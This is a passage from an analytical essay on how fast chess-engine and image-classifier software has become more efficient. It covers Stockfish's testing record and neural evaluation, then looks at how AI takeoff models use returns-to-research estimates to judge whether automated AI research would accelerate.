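| Engines compared | Years | Conditions | Efficiency factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fritz and Stockfish 8 | 1995 to 2016 | Level of the 1995 champion | About 50x | 3.5 years |
| Deep Shredder 10 and Komodo 8 | 2006 to 2014 | Desktop against smartphone | More than 50x | Under 17 months |
| Stockfish 3 and 13 | 2013 to 2021 | Very fast games | 32x | 19 months |
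| Houdini 6 and Stockfish 18 | 2017 to 2026 | 15 minutes against 9 seconds | More than 100x | Under 15 months |
| Stockfish 14 and 17 | 2021 to 2024 | Fast games | About 6x | 15 months |
| Stockfish 14 and 17 | 2021 to 2024 | Slower games | About 16x | 10 months |

The smartphone match is the 2014 experiment that Regan cites. Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, dates the older engine to 2006, which makes it eight years old at the time, not ten. The implied doubling time is therefore shorter than Regan's description suggests. Komodo won 5 to 1, but Silver had to enter the moves by hand and played only six games. His article appeared on the website of ChessBase, which sold Komodo.

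In a more recent and somewhat larger match, described in *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre* (2026), the hobbyist Agron Kovaci gave Houdini 6 a hundred times as long as Stockfish 18, and Stockfish still scored 65.5 out of 100. Houdini did better in Kovaci's wider test with the same handicap, scoring 50.6% in 400 games against twenty modern engines. An efficiency gain of about 100x over Houdini 6 therefore seems typical of modern engines, with a larger gain for Stockfish.

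The level of play may not cause all of the difference in the table. Chess software may have improved faster after 2005, and the most recent comparisons include the switch to neural evaluation. Only the two rows for Stockfish 14 and 17 compare the same pair of engines under different conditions.

A reader of Christiano's figures suggested a simple model in which better software adds the same number of rating points every year, while each doubling of computing power adds fewer points than the one before. If computing power doubles at regular intervals, hardware contributes most of the gain at first and software most of it later. The reader offered this only as a guess, but it would help explain why Hyatt's long view on TalkChess favoured hardware and Blass's recent evidence favoured software.

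hippke found that the advantage of modern software shrank on very slow machines, such as computers from the era of the 386. He suspected that it would stay below three orders of magnitude there however good the software became, since any algorithm is limited when the machine can examine only a few positions.

### A regression over six decades

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found that computing power explained 88% of the variation in chess programs' ratings, which seems to contradict the matches. They collected ratings and search speeds for programs from 1957 to 2019 and fitted a straight line to the rating against the logarithm of positions examined per second. A tenfold increase in speed went with a gain of 242 points, or about 73 per doubling. Everything else, including algorithms that improved independently of hardware, accounted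 for the remaining 12% of the variation.

In hippke's experiment, Stockfish 8 lost 500 rating points over eight halvings of computing power, or about 208 points for each tenfold cut. This agrees fairly well with the 200 points that the Deep Blue team had planned on.

The 88% is not comparable with hippke's shares, however, because the method cannot separate the effect of hardware from that of software that improved at the same time. Programs of the 2010s ran on faster computers than those of the 1970s and also used better algorithms. When both improve steadily, a line fitted to speed alone attributes much of the gain from algorithms to speed. Thompson and colleagues partly accept this in their conclusion, where they write that the share for computing power implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use it. In Christiano's terms, that share combines bigger computers with software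 adapted to them, and it may also include some of the better software.

Their measure of computing power, positions per second, also depends partly on how efficient the code is.

Thompson and colleagues argue that the link is causal because engineers in these fields have shown by experiment that more computing improves results. Those experiments and hippke's matches show that speed helps, but not how much of the historical gain came from it. Thompson's team also repeated the analysis using changes from one observation to the next instead of overall levels, to remove the shared upward trend. The share of variation explained for chess fell from 88% to 3%, and a tenfold increase in speed was associated with a gain of only 93 points, with a standard error of 55. They point out that this test may be too strict, because programmers can take years to make full use of new hardware.

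Hardware's share of the rating gain depends heavily on which of the two slopes is used. Over the whole period, ratings rose by 37.6 points a year and search speed by 38% a year. At 242 points per tenfold increase in speed, hardware would account for about 34 of those points, or 90%. At 93 points, it would account for 13, or about a third. Using hippke's 208 points gives 29, or 77%, but this assumes that extra speed helped the programs of 1957 as much as it helped Stockfish 8.

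## 2013 to 2026: Stockfish's record and the move to neural evaluation

The six-decade regression could not separate better software from faster machines because both improved together. Since 2013 the developers of Stockfish have tested new versions against old ones on the same machines, so their record reflects software progress alone, and in much finer detail than the older rating lists. However, the record consists of rating gains, which have to be converted into computation. Since 2020 it also includes the effect of a neural network, which takes a lot of computation to train before the engine can use it.

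### How a change gets into Stockfish

Volunteers write Stockfish, and other volunteers lend their computers to test it through a network called Fishtest. The project introduced Fishtest with version 3 in 2013 and called it the main news of that release. By version 16, ten years later, its developers could test ideas on tens of thousands of processor cores.

When a programmer proposes a change, Fishtest plays the changed engine against the current one. In the first games, each side has 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move. If the change passes, Fishtest repeats the test with a minute plus 0.6 seconds per move. As results arrive, it compares two hypotheses, for example that the change adds no rating points and that it adds about two. It stops when the results favour one hypothesis over the other by about 19 to 1.

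Most accepted changes are tiny. *Stockfish*, a thread on the Open Chess forum that reprints accepted changes, includes one from May 2025 that adjusted a penalty in the engine's calculations. The modified engine won 8,358 fast games, lost 8,050 and drew 15,240. Another 177,720 games at a slower speed showed a gain of 1.2 points. If each side used only its starting minute, the slower games would have taken one core about eight months, or 10,000 cores 36 minutes.

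The project also accepts simplifications that add no playing strength, as long as the tests show no meaningful loss. Because the games run on a clock, a change that improves the choice of moves but slows the program must add more strength than the slowdown takes away. Fishtest therefore selects for runtime efficiency on current processors.

### Converting rating points into computation

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, used this record to estimate the returns to research effort. They first converted 255 measurements of Stockfish's rating into computation with the formula

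efficiency factor = exp(Elo gain ÷ 142.987),

where exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Under this formula, each doubling of efficiency is worth 142.987 × ln 2, or about 99 points. Erdil and colleagues found that Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year between 2013 and 2024.

Erdil and colleagues do not specify whether the 55% is a compounded or a continuous annual rate. If it is compounded, efficiency grows by a factor of 1.55 each year and doubles every 19 months. If it is continuous, the natural logarithm of efficiency rises by 0.55 each year, so efficiency grows by a factor of 1.73 each year and doubles every 15 months. The continuous reading is very probably right, since they calculate other growth rates from logarithms. Stockfish's ratings also support it. In the project's tests, version 13 rated 631 points above version 3. Dividing that gain by 142.987 gives 4.41, or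 0.55 a year over eight years.

Erdil and colleagues took the conversion from an experiment reported in *Useful data*. The project made the engine slightly faster and measured the effect in games played at one minute plus 0.6 seconds per move. A 4% speed-up added 4.7 points, 8% added 12.2 and 16% added 20.9. Fitting a logarithmic curve to these three results gives exactly 142.987. The formula therefore extrapolates from speed-ups of at most 16% to gains of a hundredfold or more.

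The constant is uncertain even within that small range. Given the reported errors, it could be anywhere from about 128 to 158, so 631 points could convert to anything from 138x to 54x. The same experiment in 10-second games gives a constant of about 210, because extra time adds more strength in shorter games.

Direct matches provide a check. In hippke's very fast games, version 3 needed 32 times as much computation to draw level with version 13. The later matches between versions 14 and 17 provide two more comparisons:

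| Versions | Source of the rating gap | Gap in Elo | Factor from the formula | Factor from unequal-compute matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 13 | Independent list | 379 | 14x | 32x |
| 3 and 13 | Self-play | 631 | 82x | 32x |
| 14 and 17 | Self-play, fast games | 165 | 3.2x | 6x |
| 14 and 17 | Self-play, slower games | 164 | 3.1x | 16x |

The first two rows differ because rating gaps tend to be larger in self-play than on an independent list. The constant comes from self-play, so 631 is the better figure for the formula. The result is still well above 32x, perhaps partly because of the speed of hippke's games. With the fast-game constant of 210, 631 points convert to only 20x. The match result lies between these two conversions and is also uncertain, with a plausible range of 20x to 50x.

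The measured gain also depends on the choice of opening positions. *Useful data* reports a tournament among versions 7 to 15 with three sets of openings. Version 15's lead over version 7 was 555, 628 or 661 points, depending on the set. The formula converts these leads to gains of 48x, 81x and 102x, although the engines and the time allowed were the same.

In that tournament, with the middle set of openings, 20% more time added 38 points to version 7 but only 25 to version 15. Converting the points gained at each step between versions with the values measured for those versions, instead of a single constant, reduces the 81x to about 27x. Over the six years and three months between the two releases, 27x is a doubling every 16 months.

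The formula errs in the other direction for versions 14 and 17. In their slower games, each doubling of version 14's time was worth about 38 points, not the formula's 99, so a lead of 164 points represents much more computation than the formula implies. The 15-month doubling time is a reasonable average, but no single constant works across the whole record, so the formula is much less reliable for comparing one period with another.

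Over longer periods, even a modest disagreement between rating lists has a large effect on the estimated gain. In the 2024 TalkChess thread *Progress over the last 18 years*, Graham Banks put Stockfish 17 about 950 points above the 2006 engine Spike 1.1 on one list. Another participant cited a gap of more than 1,100 points on a different list. The formula converts these gaps to gains of 770x and 2,200x.

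### How NNUE works

Until August 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions with rules that programmers had written and tuned. It then added the option of using NNUE, an "efficiently updatable neural network" first used in programs for shogi, or Japanese chess.

The network's inputs record which pieces stand on which squares, and each input is either on or off. For each of its outputs, the first layer adds up the weights of the inputs that are on. A few small layers then turn these sums into a single number, the evaluation.

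Most moves change only a few inputs. When a knight moves to an empty square, one input switches off and another switches on. The program keeps the first layer's sums from the previous position, subtracts the weights for the old square and adds those for the new one. If 30 inputs are on and the layer has 256 sums, calculating them from scratch takes 7,680 additions (30 × 256), while updating them takes 512 additions and subtractions (2 × 256).

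In 2023, the Stockfish project measured the benefit of these updates by turning them off. Speed fell from 1.29 million to 0.70 million positions a second, which lowered the engine's rating by 68 points. The updates therefore made the engine 1.85 times faster. The conversion formula gives a speedup of 1.6 times for a 68-point gain, so it is fairly accurate for this small change.

Stockfish's neural network evaluates a position in less than a microsecond, according to the project's FAQ. A GPU is efficient only when it can do many calculations at once, but Stockfish's search examines positions one after another and uses each result to decide which branches to skip. The network is therefore better suited to a CPU.

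The network still takes longer to run than the old rules. On the same model of processor, Stockfish searched 2.30 million positions a second in its last version before NNUE and 1.29 million in 2023. The two tests used different positions, so the ratio is approximate, but each position seems to take nearly twice as long with the network. An efficiency factor counted in nodes would be too high by about the same ratio.

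NNUE made up for the lost speed by evaluating positions more accurately. The search was about as wide as before. From the starting position, the last version without NNUE examined 40.6 million nodes to reach a nominal depth of 30 plies, and version 12, the first release with it, examined 41.4 million. Later versions searched more narrowly. Version 10 needs about 338 times as many nodes as version 17 to reach a depth of 49, but this ratio does not measure the gain in efficiency, because version 17 skips many more branches.

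### The jump of 2020

In 40,000-game tests in August 2020, Stockfish's rating rose sharply once the developers added NNUE, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. Version 12 came out in September, less than eight months after version 11. In the tournament among versions 7 to 15, it was 174 points stronger than version 11 with two of the three sets of openings and 217 points stronger with the third.

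Computer Chess Index (2026), an independent rating list, reports the gain as 168 points in its fastest games, 105 at the middle speed and 90 in its slowest. Under the formula, gains of 90 to 217 points correspond to efficiency gains of 1.9x to 4.6x.

This one change accounts for much of Stockfish's average rate of progress. Without its 174 points, the gain between versions 3 and 13 falls from 631 points to 457, and the doubling time lengthens from 15 months to about 21. The calculation is rough because the 174 and 631 figures come from games played at different speeds.

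Progress also accelerated after the switch. Versions 7 to 11 gained 231 points in four years with the old design, while versions 12 to 15 gained 222 in about 19 months. A likely reason is that developers could now improve the evaluation by changing the network or its training data, without devising each new rule themselves.

### Computation spent before the game

Stockfish's network learns from positions that another program has already scored. The developers trained version 18's network on over 100 billion positions scored by Leela Chess Zero, an engine with a much larger network. For version 19, they used hundreds of billions of positions and had a strong Leela network rescore them all.

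At 1.29 million positions a second, Stockfish could examine 100 billion positions on one core in under a day. Scoring them with Leela takes far more arithmetic per position, and Leela's network had to be trained first. The developers then train the small network on graphics processors. Counts of nodes or seconds per move include none of this work.

The gain in runtime efficiency gives users a move of the same quality in less time. However, it overstates how much the underlying ideas improved, because part of it came from extra computation in training. A small image classifier trained for many epochs also gains runtime efficiency this way. Nobody appears to have published the total computation used to produce Stockfish's networks, so there is no figure to compare with the gain.

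Endgame tables are also computed in advance. Adding tables for positions with up to six pieces gave version 11 about 16 points, version 12 about 7 and version 15 less than 3. The networks have apparently learned much of what the tables used to add.

### AlphaZero, Leela and the cost of training

Leela follows the design of AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first described in 2017. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its large neural network evaluates each position and identifies promising moves, which the search concentrates on. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, whose results DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

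In its match against Stockfish, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. This thousandfold difference greatly overstates any saving in arithmetic, because AlphaZero had to run a large network on specialised chips for each position. Hand-written evaluation also continued to improve. According to the Stockfish project, version 11, the last release without a network, was 150 Elo points stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero.

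For programs of this kind, unlike the older engines, researchers can measure how much training computation it takes to reach a given playing strength. The published comparisons come mostly from the board game Go. Hernandez and Brown calculated that AlphaZero needed one-eighth as much training computation as its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, to reach the same level at Go. The two programs were a year apart, so efficiency doubled every four months. For the video game Dota 2, OpenAI trained a second system with one-fifth as much computation two months after the first.

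Hernandez and Brown caution that these gains are not comparable with the rates for image classifiers, because each came mainly from one research group over a short time. The second version of a new method often needs much less compute than the first. Still, if training for Go had become only a further 3 times more efficient over the next five years, its average rate over the whole period would have matched the rate for vision.

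David Wu's 2019 paper, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reports that KataGo, an open-source Go program, needed 50 times less computation than similar self-play programs. KataGo surpassed Facebook's ELF OpenGo after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics processors, whereas ELF OpenGo had used thousands for two weeks. The two programs appeared close together in time, so the 50-fold figure reflects how inefficient the earlier program was more than how fast the field was improving.

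These results suggest that training efficiency in game programs can rise very quickly, but the chess record can't show whether it rose faster than runtime efficiency. Most of that record comes from engines that had no training run in the usual sense. For the years since 2020, a fair comparison would require training networks from different dates until each reached the same rating. It would have to include the computation used to generate and score the training positions. It would also need a rule for whether to count all, some or none of Leela's training toward Stockfish's total. No such series appears to exist. Of the two cases, only image classifiers have both measurements.

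### Stockfish in late 2026

Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, is the latest major version. The project's stated gains have been steady, but those on the independent index have been smaller and less regular:

| Version | Release | Stated gain over the previous major version | Index gain, fastest games | Index gain, slowest games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | June 2023 | Up to 50 | 54 | 22 |
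| 17 | September 2024 | Up to 46 | 7 | 17 |
| 18 | January 2026 | Up to 46 | 31 | 27 |
| 19 | September 2026 | Up to 44 | Not yet rated in March 2026 | Not yet rated in March 2026 |

The best development version since Stockfish 19 was 9 points ahead of it on the rating list that Stefan Pohl updated on 11 November 2026. Other testers can barely tell recent versions apart. In an amateur tournament that SCCT (2026) reported in February, version 18, which drew 73% of its games, finished 3 points above version 17, with an error margin of 5 points on each.

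Draws make strong engines look closer in strength than they are. The Stockfish project gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner clearly played better but scored only 58.5%, a lead of about 60 Elo. Counting only the wins and losses would imply a lead of 391 Elo. Top engines of similar strength now draw almost every game from balanced openings, especially with plenty of time.

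Testers therefore often start games from positions that already favour one side. They play each opening twice, swapping colours, so that neither engine benefits overall. In the slower games between versions 14 and 17, version 17 led by 164 points from unbalanced openings and by 72 from more balanced ones.

The project also uses a measure that ignores tied pairs of games:

100 × log10(pairs won ÷ pairs lost),

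with 2–0 results counted twice. On this scale, version 17's lead was 221 with the unbalanced openings and 205 with the balanced ones. The two sets of games agree closely once the ties are gone. The two measures can even rank improvements differently. Version 15 was only 36 Elo stronger than version 14 in the project's tests but won nine times as many pairs as it lost. Version 19 gained up to 44 Elo over its predecessor, yet won only a little more than three times as many pairs as it lost.

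Rating gains can be small even when efficiency is improving as fast as before. The stated gains from version 15 to version 19 total at most 186 points in just under four and a half years. If each doubling is worth 99 points, efficiency doubled every 28 months. If it is worth 38 points, as measured for version 14 in slower games, efficiency doubled every 11 months. The 38-point figure is probably closer for recent versions, since direct matches between versions 14 and 17 imply a doubling every 10 to 15 months. A match between versions 17 and 19 with unequal thinking times would show whether that pace has continued.

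## 2023 to 2026: how takeoff models use the chess and vision figures

A doubling time measures how fast software improved while people were working on it. Takeoff models need an estimate of how that pace would change if AI systems did the work. The change depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find, which several modellers have estimated from the records of Stockfish and image classifiers.

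### The law of motion

Most of these models use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe productivity growth:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ.

Here A is efficiency, E is research effort and θ is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as efficiency rises. If β is 1, doubling A halves the growth rate that a given amount of effort produces. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more effort is applied at once. It is usually thought to be below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the growth rate takes four times the effort.

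The ratio r = λ ÷ β is called the returns to research effort. If efficiency and effort have both grown at steady rates for a long time, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. An r of 2 then means that efficiency doubles twice each time effort doubles. Under such steady growth, cumulative effort grows at the same rate as current effort, so some authors define r using cumulative effort.

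Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies the equation to a future in which AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Research effort is then E = c × A, where c is the computing power of the chips and A is the amount of research that each unit of computation yields. Substituting this into the law gives

growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β).

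If r is above 1, λ is larger than β, and growth speeds up as A rises. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before, a factor below 1. These doubling times add up to a finite total, so the equation predicts infinite efficiency by a definite date, though real software would reach some limit first. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

Forethought illustrates both cases with its toy example, in which one AI researcher takes two months to write the two papers needed to halve the computation per researcher. If the number of papers needed triples with each halving, r is 0.63. Two researchers then take three months to write the six papers for the second halving, and four researchers take four and a half months to write the 18 for the third. If the number of papers rises by only half each time, r is 1.7, the second halving takes a month and a half,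 and all the later ones happen within eight months of the start.

The substitution E = c × A works only if A is runtime efficiency, because a gain in training efficiency does not by itself let more copies run. If only training efficiency improves, research effort stays constant, and each doubling of training efficiency takes 2^β times as long as the last, however high λ is. Training gains can still increase research effort if developers use them to build smaller or more capable systems, but a takeoff model must then include a rule for converting training gains into runtime gains.

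### Stockfish and its tests

To estimate r for Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests that Fishtest completed per day, averaged over the previous 30 days. They fitted the law to these counts and their 255 efficiency measurements, allowing for random fluctuations and for sudden jumps such as the arrival of NNUE in 2020. The best fit has λ at 0.392 and β at 0.476, which makes r about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. At that value, each doubling of efficiency on fixed hardware would take about 6% longer than the one before. But an r of 1 is little more than one standard error away, so the data do not rule out acceleration.

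Dividing Stockfish's 55% annual efficiency growth by the 23% annual growth in the number of tests would give an r of 2.4, very different from the fitted value. This shortcut can mislead if efficiency and testing have not settled into steady growth together. Early in a project, easy improvements can raise efficiency quickly even if effort hardly grows. With the fitted r, a 23% annual rise in tests would eventually sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year, so the fit implies that much of the 55% growth was temporary.

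Erdil and colleagues also checked whether the number of tests helped explain progress at all. A model that included it fitted significantly better than one that ignored it (p = 0.004), and predicted the last fifth of the data slightly better. They still call the evidence weaker than they would like. Volunteers may run more tests when the engine seems to be improving quickly, in which case progress would also be driving effort. The estimate of r also depends on whether one counts only the people working on leading engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. The narrower count can grow much faster in a young field, which would give a lower r.

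A Fishtest run is also an odd measure of research effort for a takeoff model. It uses donated processor time to test an idea a programmer has already had, so the number of runs measures experiments at least as much as thinking. On a fixed stock of chips, greater efficiency would let more automated researchers run but would not necessarily provide more computation for experiments. Fishtest plays timed games, so a more efficient engine does not finish a test sooner. If testing capacity limited Stockfish's progress, adding programmers without adding machines would have helped less than an r of 0.83 suggests.

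The estimate also depends on the conversion from Elo to computation, which values every doubling of speed at 99 points. In the law of motion, r is inversely proportional to that value. If a doubling were worth less than about 82 points throughout the record, the same fit would give an r above 1. Using the value from 10-second games, about 146 points, would lower r to 0.56. For recent versions in slower games, a doubling was worth only about 38 points. That figure can't be applied to the whole record, but it suggests that using a constant value makes recent progress look slower than it was, which would bias r downwards. The standard error of 0.15 does not include this uncertainty.

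### Vision's single growth rate

For image classifiers, Erdil and colleagues used one number, the nine-month doubling time that Erdil and Besiroglu had estimated for training efficiency, because they had no series of measurements. To measure effort, they counted everyone who had written a paper that OpenAlex, a database of research publications, lists under both computer vision and deep learning.

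One growth rate is not enough to determine both λ and β, so they used Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of plausible values, called the prior, and narrows it using the data. The prior for r had a median of 1 and a 90% interval of about 0.03 to 37.5. After the update, the median was 1.4 and the interval was 0.8 to 2.4.

Part of that narrowing comes from the prior. Erdil and colleagues chose its time scale so that efficiency and effort would typically both grow exponentially, which favours values of r near the simple ratio of growth rates, 1.45. They say this choice matters considerably, and that there is too little data to test whether the model fits. The calculation also appears to use the nine-month figure as if it were exact, although the original estimate had a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

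The ratio of 1.45 implies that the number of authors doubled about every 13 months. Dividing 13 months by a different doubling time for efficiency gives the corresponding r. Hernandez and Brown found doubling times of 16 months for training and 15 months for running, which give 0.82 and 0.87. These figures are rough because the efficiency measurements cover shorter periods than the author count, but they put vision below the threshold instead of above it, and very close to Stockfish's 0.83. The apparent difference between chess and vision may therefore come mostly from how researchers measured progress.

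Epoch AI notes that the vision data concern training and do not exactly match a model in which efficiency determines how much research the chips can do. It gives more weight to Stockfish, where the data are best, and treats that result as weak evidence against acceleration. Its median estimates for three other kinds of software are above 1, but it does not consider the overall evidence strong. Hardware and software have improved at similar rates, perhaps because faster machines let researchers try more complex ideas. If so, software progress might slow if hardware stopped improving.

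### One rate for training and running

Forethought's March 2025 report, by Eth and Davidson, cites Hernandez and Brown's efficiency doubling times for vision models, 15 months for running and 16 for training. It then turns to language models because they are more likely to form the basis of automated AI research. For training, it uses an Epoch AI estimate that efficiency doubled about every eight months, not counting improvements made after the main training run. For running, it uses an informal analysis of prices, in which the amount of text a dollar buys at equal performance doubled every 3.6 months. That figure includes the effects of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson consider the first figure too slow and the second too fast, so they settle on about six months for both.

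The similar rates in vision make this assumption reasonable, but the compromise averages a training figure with a running figure, which hides any real difference between them. If each estimate were right for its own kind of efficiency, running efficiency would have improved about twice as fast as training efficiency. With the same growth in research effort, r would also be about twice as high for running, and the r for running determines how many AI researchers can run on the chips.

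Eth and Davidson do separate the two when they discuss r. They warn against reading the vision estimate of 1.4 directly as a condition for acceleration, because it concerns training, but they consider it more relevant to advanced AI than the chess estimate. After allowing for gains in capability and for improvements that multiply with better training methods, they put r at roughly 1 to 4. Holding hardware fixed lowers their estimate to 0.5 to 2.

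### The cut for fixed hardware

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, turns these considerations into a simulation. It appeared in August, a little over four months after the report by Eth and Davidson. A software intelligence explosion is a period of accelerating AI progress that comes from better software alone. The simulation starts from the vision estimate and adjusts it step by step:

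| Adjustment | r after the adjustment |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also produces more capable systems | 2.8 |
| Improvements after training, such as fine-tuning | 4 |
| No growth in computation for experiments | 3 |
| Fixed scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Improvements harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden count an improvement as a doubling of software if it helps research as much as running twice as many parallel copies of the same system. To convert training gains into this unit, they ask how many doublings of copies would be as useful as doubling the effective computation used in training. Small machine-learning experiments suggested about 1.7, and studies of human productivity about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden chose 2, which is why r doubles in the second row.

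The reduction in r for fixed hardware scale is based on the difference between the two training estimates for vision. As computers grew, researchers could look for algorithms that worked only at previously untried sizes, and each new size offered some easy improvements. A fixed stock of chips would offer no new sizes. To exclude the gains from growing hardware, Davidson and Houlden used the 16-month doubling time that Hernandez and Brown measured at a fixed accuracy. For a given growth in research effort, r is proportional to the rate of progress, so replacing a nine-month doubling time with a 16-month one multiplies r by 9/16, reducing it from 3 to 1.7.

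Chess gives some support for a cut of this kind. Stockfish 17's advantage over version 14 implies a doubling time of 15 months in fast games and 10 months in slower ones, so the same software progress looks smaller when the engines have less computation. But the ratio 9/16 doesn't isolate this effect, because most of the gap between 9 and 16 months probably comes from differences in method other than fixing the accuracy.

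The cut may also be too large because by 2019 few researchers were trying to reach AlexNet's accuracy with as little compute as possible, whereas researchers with a fixed stock of chips would concentrate on the scale they had. Without the cut, the other steps would give a final r of about 2.1 instead of 1.2.

Davidson and Houlden allow for large errors by sampling r evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.4 and 3.6. About 60% of the samples are above 1, which gives their 60% chance of initial acceleration. Centring a range of the same logarithmic width on Stockfish's 0.83 would reduce the chance to about 42%.

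The effect on speed is less dramatic, partly because their model includes computation for experiments as a second, fixed input to research. Each doubling of software takes

2^(p × (1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before, where p measures how much the pace of progress responds to more researchers working in parallel. Their median for p is 0.3. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last, and with r at 0.83 it takes about 4% more. If r stayed constant, the time per doubling after ten doublings would be 71% of its original length in the first case and 153% in the second. In the simulation r falls as software approaches its limits, so any acceleration eventually ends.

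### From training gains to running gains

In an appendix to its August report, Forethought leaves out capability and considers only how many copies can run. It assumes that a 4x gain in training efficiency brings a 2x to 4x gain in runtime efficiency. The 2x figure follows from the usual way of choosing a language model's size.

Let N be the number of parameters in the model and D the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. Processing one token takes about 2N operations, because the program multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result. Training takes about three times as much computation per token, so the whole run takes about 6 × N × D operations. Compute-optimal scaling means choosing N and D to get the best performance from a given amount of training computation. A common rule is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N gives

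training computation = 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N².

If developers keep the ratio of training data to parameters fixed, training computation grows with the square of the model's size, while the computation needed to process each token grows in proportion to its size. Suppose a better method reaches the same performance with a quarter of the training computation. The new model then has half as many parameters, trains on half as much text, and uses half as much computation per token. For example, a model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens could be replaced by one with 50 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens.

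A 4x gain in runtime efficiency would require a model with a quarter of the parameters trained on the same amount of text, or another saving, such as quantization. A method that reduced only the amount of training text would not reduce runtime compute, so even the 2x figure depends on how developers use the improvement.

The rule changes the threshold for acceleration. If runtime efficiency rises as training efficiency to the power k, the rule puts k between ½ and 1. Research effort on fixed chips is then proportional to A^k, where A is training efficiency, and the law becomes

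growth rate of A = constant × A^(kλ − β).

Progress accelerates only if r, measured on training, is above 1/k. The threshold is therefore 2 at the lower end of the rule (k = 0.5) and 1 at the upper end (k = 1). Vision's r of 1.4 exceeds the threshold only if a 4x gain in training efficiency brings at least a 2.7x gain in runtime efficiency.

Image classifiers provide a partial check on the rule. By July 2017, the best network for training was 21x more efficient than AlexNet, and the best for running was 18x more efficient. For a 21x training gain, the rule predicts a running gain of 4.6x to 21x, so 18x is near the top of the range. However, the two gains came from different sizes of ShuffleNet. EfficientNet-B0 gained 44x in training, so the rule predicts a running gain of at least 6.6x, but it gained only 2x. GoogLeNet and MobileNet also fall below the predicted range. Image classifiers see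 the same pictures many times during training, so a large part of their training gain came from fewer passes through the data rather than smaller networks.

Forethought estimates that r for runtime efficiency alone is about 1 to 2. Applying the rule directly to the vision estimate of 1.4 would give only 0.7 to 1.4. A range of 1 to 2 would fit a starting value of about 2, which is roughly what 1.4 becomes after the August report's allowance for improvements made after training. The direct measurement of runtime efficiency in vision models, which shows a 15-month doubling time, gives an r of 0.87 without any conversion, but it comes from a single pair of networks.

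### Effective compute and research taste

Runtime efficiency has a smaller role in other takeoff models. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduces the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, describes two predecessors, Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023 and *GATE*. Both multiply software efficiency by training computation to obtain "effective compute", which determines what share of research tasks AI can automate. Doubling software efficiency therefore has the same effect as doubling training computation, and its main benefit is a more capable system. The computation available for running AI workers and for experiments is a separate input in these models.

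According to Erdil and colleagues, Davidson's 2023 report estimated r by dividing growth rates, the same shortcut that gives 2.4 for Stockfish. The error may be smaller in other fields. In vision, the shortcut's estimate is close to the Bayesian median, partly because of the prior.

The AI Futures Project's model also uses effective compute, and it estimates how much AI will need by extrapolating the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete. It defines an Automated Coder as an AI system that can replace a project's entire coding staff while using no more than 5% of the project's computation. An AI that could do all the work but needed half the project's chips would not qualify, so gains in runtime efficiency could bring the milestone forward.

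Beyond that point, extra copies of the coder matter less and less, because the project runs short of computation for experiments. Further acceleration comes mainly from what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from their results. Progress in taste can feed on itself if it outpaces the growing difficulty of finding improvements, but it does not with the median settings. With those settings, if only taste improved, each doubling of the speed-up from AI research would take 20% longer than the last, although doublings get faster in 38% of simulations.

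*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* criticises Davidson and Houlden for converting every improvement into parallel workers, which it considers a less natural unit than the quality of research taste. In its own model, the difficulty of improving software still matters, but the benefit of an improvement depends on how much better the AI becomes at research. Chess engines and image classifiers offer no obvious way to measure that.

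### The objection to a single number for software

A takeoff model that uses one number for software progress combines two different gains, running more copies of an automated researcher and running better ones. If automated researchers improved as vision models did from AlexNet to EfficientNet-B0, training efficiency would rise 44x, but the same chips could run only twice as many copies. If they improved as vision models did from AlexNet to the small ShuffleNet, the same chips could run 18 times as many copies, and training efficiency would rise perhaps 7x. In the EfficientNet case, a modeller who used 44x as the gain in research effort would overstate the number of copies 22-fold.

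Quantization can let more copies of a system run without making the next system more capable. The number of AI researchers might then grow rapidly while each stayed as limited as before, and many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one who sees which experiment is worth running. So someone could expect runtime efficiency to accelerate and still doubt that intelligence would.

Davidson and Houlden try to address this objection by using parallel copies as their unit, which gives capability a value. But that value is a judgement based on loosely related evidence, and it doubles their estimate of r. Using the lower figure of 1.7 doublings throughout their calculation would reduce the final r from 1.2 to about 1.0, which is at the threshold.

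A variant that includes the time needed to train each new system separates the two channels somewhat further. As progress speeds up, training runs must become shorter, so developers have to use part of each software gain to shorten them. If the pace of progress would otherwise double after five doublings of software, in this variant it doubles after six. This slows the acceleration but doesn't change whether it occurs.

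A fuller model would use separate growth rates and values of r for training and running, but for image classifiers, the evidence on running consists of only two pairs of networks. Until better data exist, modellers can at least vary the assumed link between training gains and running gains. With the vision estimate of r = 1.4 and no other adjustments, progress slows down if a 4x training gain brings a 2x running gain, and speeds up if it brings a 4x running gain.

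## 2021 to 2026: how well chess and vision predict gains in other AI software
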